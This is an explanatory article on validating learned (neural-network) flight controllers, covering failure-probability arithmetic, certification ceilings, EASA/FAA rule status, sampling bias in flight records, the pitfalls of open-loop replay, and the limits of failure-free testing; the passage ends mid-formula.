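# Validating Learned Flight-Control Systems for Rare and Dangerous Conditions

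## What a learned flight controller is and what must be shown about it

A learned flight controller is software that moves an aircraft, or directly commands a manoeuvre, and whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules that engineers wrote. It is usually a neural network, which is a long formula of multiplications and additions. A training program sets the formula's thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Validating such a controller means producing evidence that the aircraft will stay within its safety limits in the service it will fly. Most of that service is uneventful. The difficulty lies in conditions that are rare, dangerous and thinly represented in anyone's data, such as severe wind shear (an abrupt change of wind over a short distance), stalls, and several sensors failing together.

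### The feedback loop

Flight control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's state, such as its rotation, its airspeed and the angle at which the air meets the wing. The controller compares these measurements with the targets set by the pilot or autopilot and computes a command. Actuators then move the control surfaces: the elevator for pitch, the ailerons for roll and the rudder for yaw. The aircraft responds, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats, often tens or hundreds of times a second.

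In a conventional controller the middle step is a short formula, the control law. A simple one for pitch looks like this:

elevator command = K₁ × (commanded pitch rate − measured pitch rate) + K₂ × (the same difference, summed over time)

Engineers choose the gains K₁ and K₂ using a mathematical model of the aircraft, usually with different values for different speeds and altitudes. Because the formula is short, they can calculate how the aircraft will respond to a gust and how much delay would make the control loop oscillate.

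Training replaces that formula with u = π_θ(y), where y is the set of measurements, u the command, and θ the parameters of the network π. Engineers still choose the shape of the network and the goal of the training, but an algorithm sets θ. In supervised learning, the algorithm adjusts θ until the network's outputs are close to known answers, such as an expert pilot's recorded commands. In reinforcement learning, it runs the network in a simulated aircraft, scores each flight, and adjusts θ to favor commands that preceded high scores. Either way, the network also produces commands for measurements unlike any in its training, and training does little to constrain those commands. An engineer can tell from a short formula what it will do at an unusual speed or angle, but generally has to test a network or run a heavy mathematical analysis to find out.

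The loop also means that a controller's errors affect its later inputs, unlike those of a network that sorts photographs. If the controller deflects the elevator a degree too far, the aircraft reaches a different attitude, and the next measurements are taken there. A run of small errors can carry the aircraft well outside the conditions of the training data, although the next pass through the loop often corrects an isolated mistake. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore a poor predictor of flight performance and can make it look better or worse than it is. Engineers need closed-loop tests, in which the controller's output changes its later inputs.

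Training normally ends before the aircraft enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters then stay fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA as saying that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". Fixed parameters at least mean that the controller in flight is the one engineers tested.

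### Where learning enters the loop

A learned controller acts most directly in the inner loop, the fast cycle that steadies the aircraft. For example, a network trained by reinforcement learning can hold the rotation rates of a small quadrotor by setting its motor speeds. Little or nothing stands between such a network's output and the aircraft's motion, and a bad command takes effect within a fraction of a second.

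A learned vision system works one step before the controller. TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing, uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to it. A conventional steering law turns these estimates into a steering command. Even if the steering law is faultless, the aircraft will leave the centreline if glare or worn paint spoils the estimates. A similar network can guide a landing.

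In collision avoidance, the network chooses a manoeuvre and other software flies it. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, originally relied on a very large table of precomputed decisions. Researchers trained a set of neural networks to reproduce that table in a small fraction of the memory. The inputs describe the position and speed of the other aircraft, and the output is one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The conditions that matter most include how another pilot behaves.

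Last, a network can monitor sensors. It might estimate airspeed from thrust, attitude and acceleration, and flag the reading from the pitot probe (the forward-facing tube that measures airspeed) when it differs from the estimate, as happens when ice blocks the tube. Such a monitor is not strictly a flight controller, because it commands nothing. But it needs the same kind of evidence, because if it misses a blocked probe, a downstream controller will act on a false airspeed, and if it raises a false alarm, the aircraft loses a good sensor.

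### The probability of failure

Let x stand for one operating condition, meaning everything outside the controller that affects a flight: the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, failed parts, nearby traffic, what the crew does. Let f be the operating distribution, which gives how often each condition will occur in the service for which the manufacturer seeks approval. The failure probability per flight is

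p = ∫ 1[failure at x] f(x) dx

The term 1[failure at x] equals 1 if the aircraft breaks a stated safety limit in condition x, and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the frequencies of all the conditions that end in failure. (Two flights in outwardly identical weather can end differently because of sensor noise or the timing of a gust; the formula covers this by counting the noise and the gust as part of x.)

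For a given aircraft and safety limit, the controller's design affects only the first of the two factors. The second depends on the climate, the airports, the maintenance and the crews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft meets a microburst (a violent downdraught that spreads out near the ground) on one flight in 100,000, and that its controller loses the aircraft in one microburst out of ten and never fails otherwise. Then p = 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per flight. If an airline flies the same aircraft, with identical software, to airports where microbursts are twenty times as common, p rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A campaign of 10,000 ordinary test flights would probably meet no microburst and record no failure, while one with microbursts in half of its runs would record failures in about 5 percent of runs. A controller's failure rate therefore means little unless we know which f it refers to.

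In this example, a microburst is a tail condition because it is rare under f and has a high chance of causing failure when it occurs. The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, such as crosswinds up to 25 knots on a dry or wet runway in daylight. Unlike f, it does not specify how often those conditions occur. Werner (2025) places the ODD among the central definitions in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approach, along with the concept of operations and the wider operational domain, in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*. The method for deriving the ODD is less settled. Werner (2026) proposes a step-by-step method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, noting that EASA does not specify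 tools or processes for meeting its objectives.

A tail condition, such as a 24-knot crosswind together with a failed engine, may lie well inside the ODD. An aircraft may also leave its ODD during an approach, when the wind picks up. Both cases belong in the integral. Declaring a narrow ODD lowers p only if the aircraft stays inside it, or if something on board detects that the aircraft has left and responds safely.

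### How rare a failure must be

The acceptable probability of a failure depends on its effects. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance to its certification specifications (CS-25) and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular on the matching American rule, sort failure conditions by severity and assign each class an average probability per flight hour. The last column of the table below gives the development assurance level, a grade of rigour for the engineering work, that normally goes with each class.

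| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Ceiling per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
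| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

According to the European text, as restated by the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), an extremely improbable failure condition is not expected to occur during the combined operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in that period.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is derived from a limit for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹. The 100 is a round assumption, but a learned controller still cannot be allotted the whole 10⁻⁷. The federation adds that EASA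 plans to apply the same 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

In the microburst example, if flights last two hours, a loss rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 500 times the catastrophic ceiling. To meet that ceiling, the controller could lose the aircraft in at most one of every 5,000 microbursts. Engineers mostly apply the scale to equipment that breaks or malfunctions, but a learned controller can lose an aircraft even when every part works and it runs exactly as built.

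### Why engineers trace software instead of measuring it

Despite the numerical ceiling, makers of flight software do not, for certification, measure how often it fails. A manufacturer can count how often a pump or a relay wears out, but software does not wear out. A fault in it has no effect until the triggering inputs arrive, and then it has the same effect every time. The failure rate is therefore the rate at which those inputs occur, which again depends on f. Observing a rate near 10⁻⁹ directly would take billions of flight hours.

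The standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires a disciplined development process instead of a numerical failure probability. For example, an autopilot may be required to disengage when two airspeed readings differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any piece of code back to its requirement. They write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and branches that those tests have exercised. A branch that no test has reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

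Level A is used in place of the 10⁻⁹ figure, which nobody calculates from this work. Confidence in Level A depends on how thorough the review is and on the service record of software built this way.

Training breaks the chain at several points, described in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. The network learns its intended behaviour from data, without a written requirement for each part of it. No one can interpret an individual parameter, so no one can link it to a requirement. Test coverage no longer helps engineers distinguish good tests from poor ones, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test case can reach 100 percent. Moving the network from the computers used to train it to the small processor on board can also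 introduce slight differences.

The code that runs a network is easy to trace to a requirement, because it multiplies matrices and a requirement can specify exactly that. The same few lines execute in calm air and in a stall. A good controller differs from a lethal one in the values in the matrices. Bezzecchi and colleagues also stress that a model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since it responds consistently to similar inputs. But no document specifies, condition by condition, what the response should be.

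The regulators accept this diagnosis. EASA (2026), in a paper for the Asia-Pacific conference of civil aviation directors, concedes that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from system to component. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* identifies the same gap in existing software assurance. DO-178C still applies to the surrounding code, but the parameters need some other argument, and both agencies look for it largely in measured performance. EASA calls its approach learning assurance, which means planned work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained component performs well enough on new inputs. It includes rules for the data and requires quantified bounds on how well the component generalises. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants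 requirements and evidence on characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes of input, and whether data cover the whole domain of valid inputs. Both agencies are thus bringing statistics back into software assurance, although the required probabilities are still too small to observe, which is why statistics were originally kept out.

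### Where the rules stand

EASA began with guidance, publishing a first concept paper in 2021 for Level 1 applications, which assist a human (Aviation Today, 2021). Level 2 systems act in cooperation with a human who oversees them, and Level 3 systems, classed as advanced automation, operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the assurance levels A to D.

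EASA moved from guidance towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA drew up in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), and so stops short of Level 3. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), as of 10 September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

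On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the first issue to cover reinforcement learning and Level 3. The document, which EASA (2026) calls a "vector of exploration", is draft guidance, not an approval, and was open for comment until 12 August. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a much narrower position from before this draft, in which EASA would at first accept only components trained offline with supervised learning, and none at assurance levels A or B. An inner-loop network whose failure could destroy an airliner would normally fall under level A. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, found no adequate accepted means of showing compliance for reinforcement learning.

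The FAA has proceeded case by case. Its roadmap, dated August 2024 in FAA (2024) slides, favours small steps and using existing regulation wherever possible. An applicant with a novel design agrees the means of compliance with the agency in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a compact neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to the pilot. The FAA approved the issue paper, but the network got no relief for being only a small part of a larger system. The function is advisory, keeps the pilot in the loop and is assigned level D. The case is therefore a useful precedent for the paperwork on trained parameters, but is of little use for a network that moves the elevator.

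A joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, might bring the two agencies into agreement. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on the development process, and it wants more evaluation of the trained model that will fly. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a report on the gaps that the standard leaves for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

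## Why flight records contain so few dangerous conditions

Airlines record data on every flight, but those data contain few examples of severe wind shear, stalls or double sensor failures, for two reasons that call for different remedies. Some conditions are rare under the operating distribution f. An archive ten times as large contains about ten times as many examples of these, and a rate calculated from it tends to be closer to the true one. Other conditions are missing because something kept them out. For example, a dispatcher may have rerouted the flight, or a recorder may have discarded the data. A larger archive from the same source has the same gap, so as the archive grows, a rate calculated from it converges on a wrong value. This systematic difference between the conditions in a data set and those in f is called sampling bias.

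### Rare conditions

An invented landing controller shows how much a rare condition can matter. Suppose it meets three kinds of weather, with these frequencies and chances of failure:

| Condition | Share of landings | Chance of failure | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 99% | 10⁻⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Strong gusts | 0.99% | 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Severe shear | 0.01% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
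| All landings | 100% | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Severe shear occurs on one landing in 10,000 but accounts for about 90 percent of the failure probability. A record of 10,000 landings would contain one such landing on average, with a 37 percent chance of containing none and about a 99 percent chance of containing no failures. If the controller were ten times worse in shear, losing the aircraft in one encounter out of ten, the record would still have about a 90 percent chance of containing no failures.

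More flying cures this. A million landings would include about 100 in severe shear, with about one failure among them.

Researchers can measure how often turbulence occurs because some airliners carry software that estimates its strength and sends the estimate to the ground. Sharman, Cornman and colleagues counted about 200 aircraft with this software in January 2014 (*Description and derived climatologies of automated in situ eddy-dissipation-rate reports*, 2014). The software reports the eddy dissipation rate (EDR), which describes the air rather than the jolt that a particular aircraft feels. Kaluza, Williams and colleagues analysed reports from 2017 to 2024 for flights above 8 kilometres but below the stratosphere (*Climatology of upper-tropospheric turbulence*, 2025). They found an EDR of 0.18 or more in 0.15 percent of one-minute reports, or about one minute in every 11 hours of flight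 at those heights.

That level lies between the thresholds for light turbulence (0.15) and moderate turbulence (0.22), so severe turbulence must be rarer still. The frequency also varied by season, from 0.19 percent in the northern winter to 0.1 percent in summer. In winter, places with high, cold cloud tops produced fewer than 10 percent of all reports but almost 40 percent of the turbulent ones. An aircraft that spends more time near such clouds than the average airliner therefore has a different f.

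Some equipment failures are much rarer than that. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send brief false values. These units supply airspeed, attitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The flight control computers had no learned component, and Airbus had designed them to guard against false angles. They compared the three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of these differed sharply from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and two minutes after the fault began, the computers used a false angle and commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not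 wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members.

According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, this is the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. The investigators classed the effect as hazardous and judged the flaw to be within the permitted probability. The sensor unit's fault was itself extremely rare, with three known occurrences in over 128 million hours of unit operation. Two of the three caused no upset, including one on the same aircraft in 2006. The fault was harmless unless the spikes also came at the wrong interval.

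Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations all failed to expose the flaw. Nothing prevented this condition from occurring in airline service, so continued flying eventually revealed the flaw in an accident about 16 years later.

### Avoided conditions

Airlines work hard to avoid bad weather. Dispatchers plan routes around forecast turbulence, and pilots steer around storms that appear on radar or that other crews have reported. Kaluza and colleagues therefore think turbulence is probably more common than the reports show. They could not say by how much, and they doubt the effect is easy to measure.

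Crews avoid turbulence most successfully when forecasters predict it well, when its source is visible, as with a thunderstorm, or when it covers a small area, as near a mountain range. Airliner data are therefore likely to underrepresent storms more than clear-air turbulence, and a network trained on them would have the fewest examples of the weather that dispatchers most want to avoid.

Comparing weather records with flight tracks gives a rough check. The Richardson number compares the stability of the air with its wind shear, and low values indicate air that is liable to become turbulent. Over the western North Atlantic in winter, low values occur more than 6 percent of the time in the weather data and more than 4 percent of the time along flight tracks. Flight planning may explain part of that difference, and part may come from estimating values at an aircraft's exact position, which smooths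 out the extremes.

Two common indicators of turbulence in weather archives, one of them the Richardson number, are far too imprecise to replace the missing flight data. They cannot establish how often a flight on a given route would have met turbulence if nobody had steered away. Kaluza and colleagues tested each indicator by marking the 1 percent of reports with the values most suggestive of turbulence. In each case, the marked reports included only about 20 percent of the turbulence that aircraft had measured. In winter, only 2.5 percent of the reports marked using the Richardson number were turbulent, and 3.4 percent of those marked using the other indicator. Low Richardson numbers are most common in broadly the same regions as turbulence, but the other indicator peaks too far north.

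In the landing example, suppose the record comes from an airline whose crews delay or divert nine times out of ten when severe shear threatens. Shear then makes up 0.001 percent of the recorded landings. Its contribution to the failure rate falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, and the total rate falls to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a fifth of the earlier figure. A billion landings at this airline would include about 209 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 percent, but that estimate would be about five times too low for an aircraft that does not avoid shear.

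Whether that is an error depends on what service the manufacturer wants approval for. If the controller will fly for the same airline, with the same dispatchers and diversion rules, then avoidance belongs in f and 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ is the right answer. If it will fly a cargo drone with no weather radar and no pilot to change the plan, the right answer is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers who know how much avoidance has reduced a condition's frequency can reweight the record to correct for it, but only if the record contains some instances of that condition.

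Even carefully assembled test data can contain few dangerous conditions. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) propose a method for a vision network that detects other aircraft. The applicant lists all the external conditions the system may encounter, with their expected proportions, and collects data that ideally follow those proportions. For the landing controller, a perfectly proportioned set of 10,000 landings would include only one in severe shear. Gariel and colleagues also ask for edge cases, but each one added moves the set away from the true proportions. The estimates of those proportions usually come from the same filtered records.

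They also want the final test data to come from different flights than the training data, preferably gathered by an independent party. This prevents a network from scoring well by memorising its training examples. But if both sets of flights had the same dispatchers and followed the same weather rules, both will be missing the storms that those dispatchers and rules kept aircraft away from.

### Interventions

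When an aircraft does meet a dangerous condition, the crew usually acts before anyone can see what the automation would have done. A pilot who dislikes an approach breaks it off and climbs away. A set of landings later compiled from the airline's data will not include that approach, because it did not end in a landing. Approaches flown in gusts, in wind shear or with broken equipment are disproportionately missing as a result.

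Automation also disengages when a pilot switches it off or when it reaches a built-in limit. AVweb's *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Delta A330 Turbulence Encounter* describes a flight on which the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft climbed and descended repeatedly for about two and a half minutes. Vertical acceleration ranged from 1.75 g to −0.5 g, enough to lift people out of their seats, and two of the cabin crew were seriously injured. Recordings like this are useful evidence about the air and the airframe, but they provide almost no evidence about how the autopilot would have coped, because it was not flying the aircraft during those climbs and descents.

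The same gap appears when a company flies a learned controller with a safety pilot on board. If the pilot takes over 50 times in 10,000 approaches and no approach ends badly, the recorded failure rate is zero. Without the pilot, any number of those 50 approaches might have failed, so the controller's own failure rate could be as high as 5 × 10⁻³, thousands of times the rate in the landing example. Flying a hundred times as many approaches with an equally cautious pilot would not narrow this range, because the number of takeovers would grow in proportion. To narrow it, engineers have to work out, usually in a simulator, what would have happened if the pilot had not taken over. For that they need a log of every takeover and the aircraft's state at that moment.

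### What recorders keep

Storage and transmission cost money, so most systems keep or send only part of what the sensors measure. The turbulence software is a well-documented example. According to Kaluza and colleagues, it works from measurements of the vertical wind taken eight times a second. Every five seconds it estimates the EDR from the last ten seconds of data, and from the 12 estimates in each minute it keeps the median and the peak. The aircraft then sends a routine report every 15 or 20 minutes. It sends extra reports only if turbulence passes one of these triggers:

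- a median above 0.06 in four of the last six minutes
- a peak above 0.12 in three of the last six minutes
- any single peak above 0.18

These rules can make turbulence seem more or less common than it is. Engineers who use only the triggered reports will greatly overestimate its frequency. If they use all the reports, they have to decide what to assume about the minutes without one. The American archive that supplied the data fills those minutes with zeros on some flights but not on others. Kaluza and colleagues kept only flights with a value for every minute and counted only peaks of 0.18 or more, the lowest level that always triggers a report. *In situ turbulence observations from commercial aircraft*, a meteorological conference abstract, describes some airlines that report every minute and others that report only at certain levels of turbulence.

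Even a complete set of such reports would be of limited use for testing a controller. A peak of 0.3 in some minute of a flight means that the air was rough, but a controller responds to a particular sequence of gusts, which the software discarded after calculating its summary. Airlines' own monitoring programmes can also miss useful flights. They typically flag flights on which some value, such as the rate of descent near the ground, passed a set limit, and analysts spend most of their time on those. A flight in dangerous air that the crew handled well may pass no limit and attract no attention, although it would make an excellent test case.

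Sensor failures cause a further difficulty because a recorder stores what the sensors measured, even when it is wrong. If ice blocks two of the three pitot probes, the archive contains two false airspeeds and one true one, with no label to identify the true one. Engineers can often reconstruct the true value from other measurements, but each flight requires expert work. Automatic data cleaning before training may well delete the whole episode as corrupt.

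### Test flights

Much flight testing takes place in good weather, even though the test team chooses the conditions and is not subject to the airlines' filters. To measure how an aircraft responds to a movement of the elevator, the team needs still air, because a gust adds motion that is hard to separate from the response. Bad weather also adds risk when the aircraft's behaviour is not yet fully known.

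Test programmes are small, too. A thousand hours at cruising height, in weather like that of the airliners in the study by Kaluza and colleagues, would include about 90 minutes of turbulence at an eddy dissipation rate of 0.18 or more. A team that waits for clear days would collect less. Manufacturers do seek out some bad conditions, such as strong crosswinds and natural ice, and those flights provide some of the best data on them. But they normally look for one difficulty at a time. Test pilots, like airline pilots, would try to avoid a crosswind combined with ice and a failed sensor. Repeating the programme on the same schedule adds hours of calm air but no data on these combinations.

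### Changes after the data were collected

Flight records cover only past flights, on particular routes and aircraft. The turbulence archive is limited to flights to or from United States airports, and about half of its winter reports come from over the country itself, where turbulence is less frequent than over the North Atlantic and North Pacific. An airline that flies mainly across those oceans in winter would probably underestimate how often its aircraft will meet turbulence if it relied on the archive's overall average.

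Kaluza and colleagues cite several studies in which climate models project that conditions favourable to turbulence will become more common near the storm tracks as the climate changes. Those studies use the same type of indicator that detected only about a fifth of measured turbulence, so they are stronger evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

A long safety record can quickly lose its relevance as aircraft change, as a case from 2025 shows. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising near Tampa, on its way from Cancún to Newark, when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), gives preliminary data from the American authorities. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and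 it probably occurred while control was switching between two of the elevator aileron computers, which help to drive the control surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports the American investigators' preliminary findings that the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and that 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports Airbus's explanation that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. But EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the original order in July, calls a computer malfunction only a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The worst case it describes is an elevator movement that overstresses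 the aircraft's structure. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change.

As on the Qantas flight, the software was conventional and had no learned components. But EASA attributes the weakness to a software update, so it had not gone undetected through decades of service. The remedy in the original order was to go back from the new version, L104, to the previous one, L103+. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had listed L104 in February 2024 among improvements to the protection of the flight envelope. In SCSC (2026), a newsletter for safety engineers, one author suspects that the update added a function whose data the other channels did not cross-check, but calls this a guess because the American investigation was still open in May 2026.

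The A320 family had flown for decades, but hours flown with the earlier software provided no evidence about a function that only the new version had. Retraining a network makes this problem worse. Engineers who update conventional code can list the lines they changed and argue that the rest behaves as before, but retraining usually changes most or all of a network's parameters, so there may be no unchanged part to which the earlier service record still applies.

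### Why replaying recorded flights misleads

Engineers can replay the few dangerous flights in the archives to test a new controller. They feed it the recorded measurements one time step after another and compare its commands with those that the pilot or the old controller gave. Replay is easy to run and needs no simulator, but it breaks the feedback loop because the new controller's commands don't affect the measurements it receives next. Those measurements come from the states that the pilot or the old controller reached.

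In an invented example, an aircraft enters wind shear on approach and its airspeed drops from 140 knots to 130. The pilot adds full thrust within a second, and the speed recovers. A new controller that takes three seconds to react would let the speed fall much further in flight, perhaps to 115 knots, close to a stall. But if engineers test the controller by replaying the recording, the recorded speed is already rising by the time it reacts, so its late command looks like a small difference from the pilot's response during a recovery that was going well. The recording contains no measurements at 115 knots because the pilot never let the speed fall that far.

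A little arithmetic shows how large the discrepancy can become. Let eₖ be the difference at step k between the aircraft's pitch attitude under the new controller and the attitude in the recording. Suppose the new controller's commands add an error of d degrees at every step, and that a fraction a of any existing difference remains one step later. Then

eₖ₊₁ = a × eₖ + d

In a replay, each step starts again from the recorded attitude, so eₖ is always zero and no step can show a difference larger than d. Suppose d is 0.1 degrees and there are ten steps a second. In steady flight, the aircraft and controller together might remove a tenth of any difference at each step (a = 0.9). The difference would then level off at 1 degree, which is ten times the replay's figure but probably harmless. Near a stall, where the controls lose much of their effect, the difference might instead grow by 5 percent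 at each step (a = 1.05) and reach about 21 degrees after five seconds. The replay score is 0.1 in both cases, so its error is largest in the conditions for which engineers most need the test.

Replay can also underrate a safe controller. Two pilots may move the controls quite differently in the same gust and both land safely. A controller that flies like the second pilot will score badly at every step against a recording of the first.

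Some components do not have this problem. If a network only monitors the sensors and raises a flag, its output does not affect the next measurement, so recorded flights test it fairly until someone connects the flag to the controls. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images, like the one Gariel and colleagues describe, can be scored image by image on recorded flights. TaxiNet is harder to test this way. Recorded images can test its estimates of the distance from the centreline, but if a pilot steered, nearly all the images will come from close to the line. They provide little evidence of what the network would estimate from ten metres off, a position it might reach through its own errors.

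Engineers can reuse the parts of a recording that the controller does not influence, above all the wind. If the recorder stored enough detail, they can reconstruct the wind along the flight path and have the new controller fly a simulated aircraft through it, so that its mistakes affect the rest of the flight. But they know the wind only along the original aircraft's path, and a controller that descends faster or drifts to one side will enter air where nobody measured the wind.

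## What a test record without failures can prove

Suppose engineers fly a learned controller through n closed-loop tests and it never breaks a safety limit. Assume for now that they drew the test conditions at random from the operating distribution f, and that the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next. If the controller fails with probability p per test, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A very good controller will nearly always produce such a record, and a mediocre one will sometimes produce it by luck. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its chance falls to 5 percent, so they solve

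(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 landings without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the controller fails on no more than about one landing in 3,300.

The same formula applies to flight hours. Engineers need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a catastrophic failure to claim a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the maximum allowed for such failures. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that many hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years.

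The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It is not the probability that the controller is good enough. A controller that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. The landing controller with a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ would need about 2.7 million landings without a failure to demonstrate that figure, and it would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in that many. A controller has a 95 percent chance of passing only if its true failure probability is nearly 60 times lower than the claimed figure.

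Real tests are often less independent than the formula requires. Suppose the 10,000 landings took place at one airport over 200 days, 50 a day, and the day's weather alone determines whether the controller fails. Each day's 50 landings then have the same outcome, so the record amounts to 200 tests and the bound is 1.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a run fails when the run before it failed.

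### Why testing alone cannot reach 10⁻⁹

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several ways around this arithmetic and rejects them all. The paper, written at NASA, considers conventional software with a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

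Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement also takes too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs whose bugs had been found one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But frequent bugs show up early and rare ones late, so the waits between fixes grow. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

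Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests, because redundant programs may fail together. Suppose three teams write three versions of a program, each version fails on one run in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, and confirming a sufficiently low rate takes as long as testing the whole system. The problem is probably worse for three neural networks trained on one archive, since none of them will have seen the storms missing from it.

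Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach the required figure in 1.3 years, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use. Cheap computing has since weakened this part of their argument. If 10,000 processors each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would accumulate 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months. But those hours count towards the bound only if the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one and the simulated weather and failures follow f.

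Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For that observer, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

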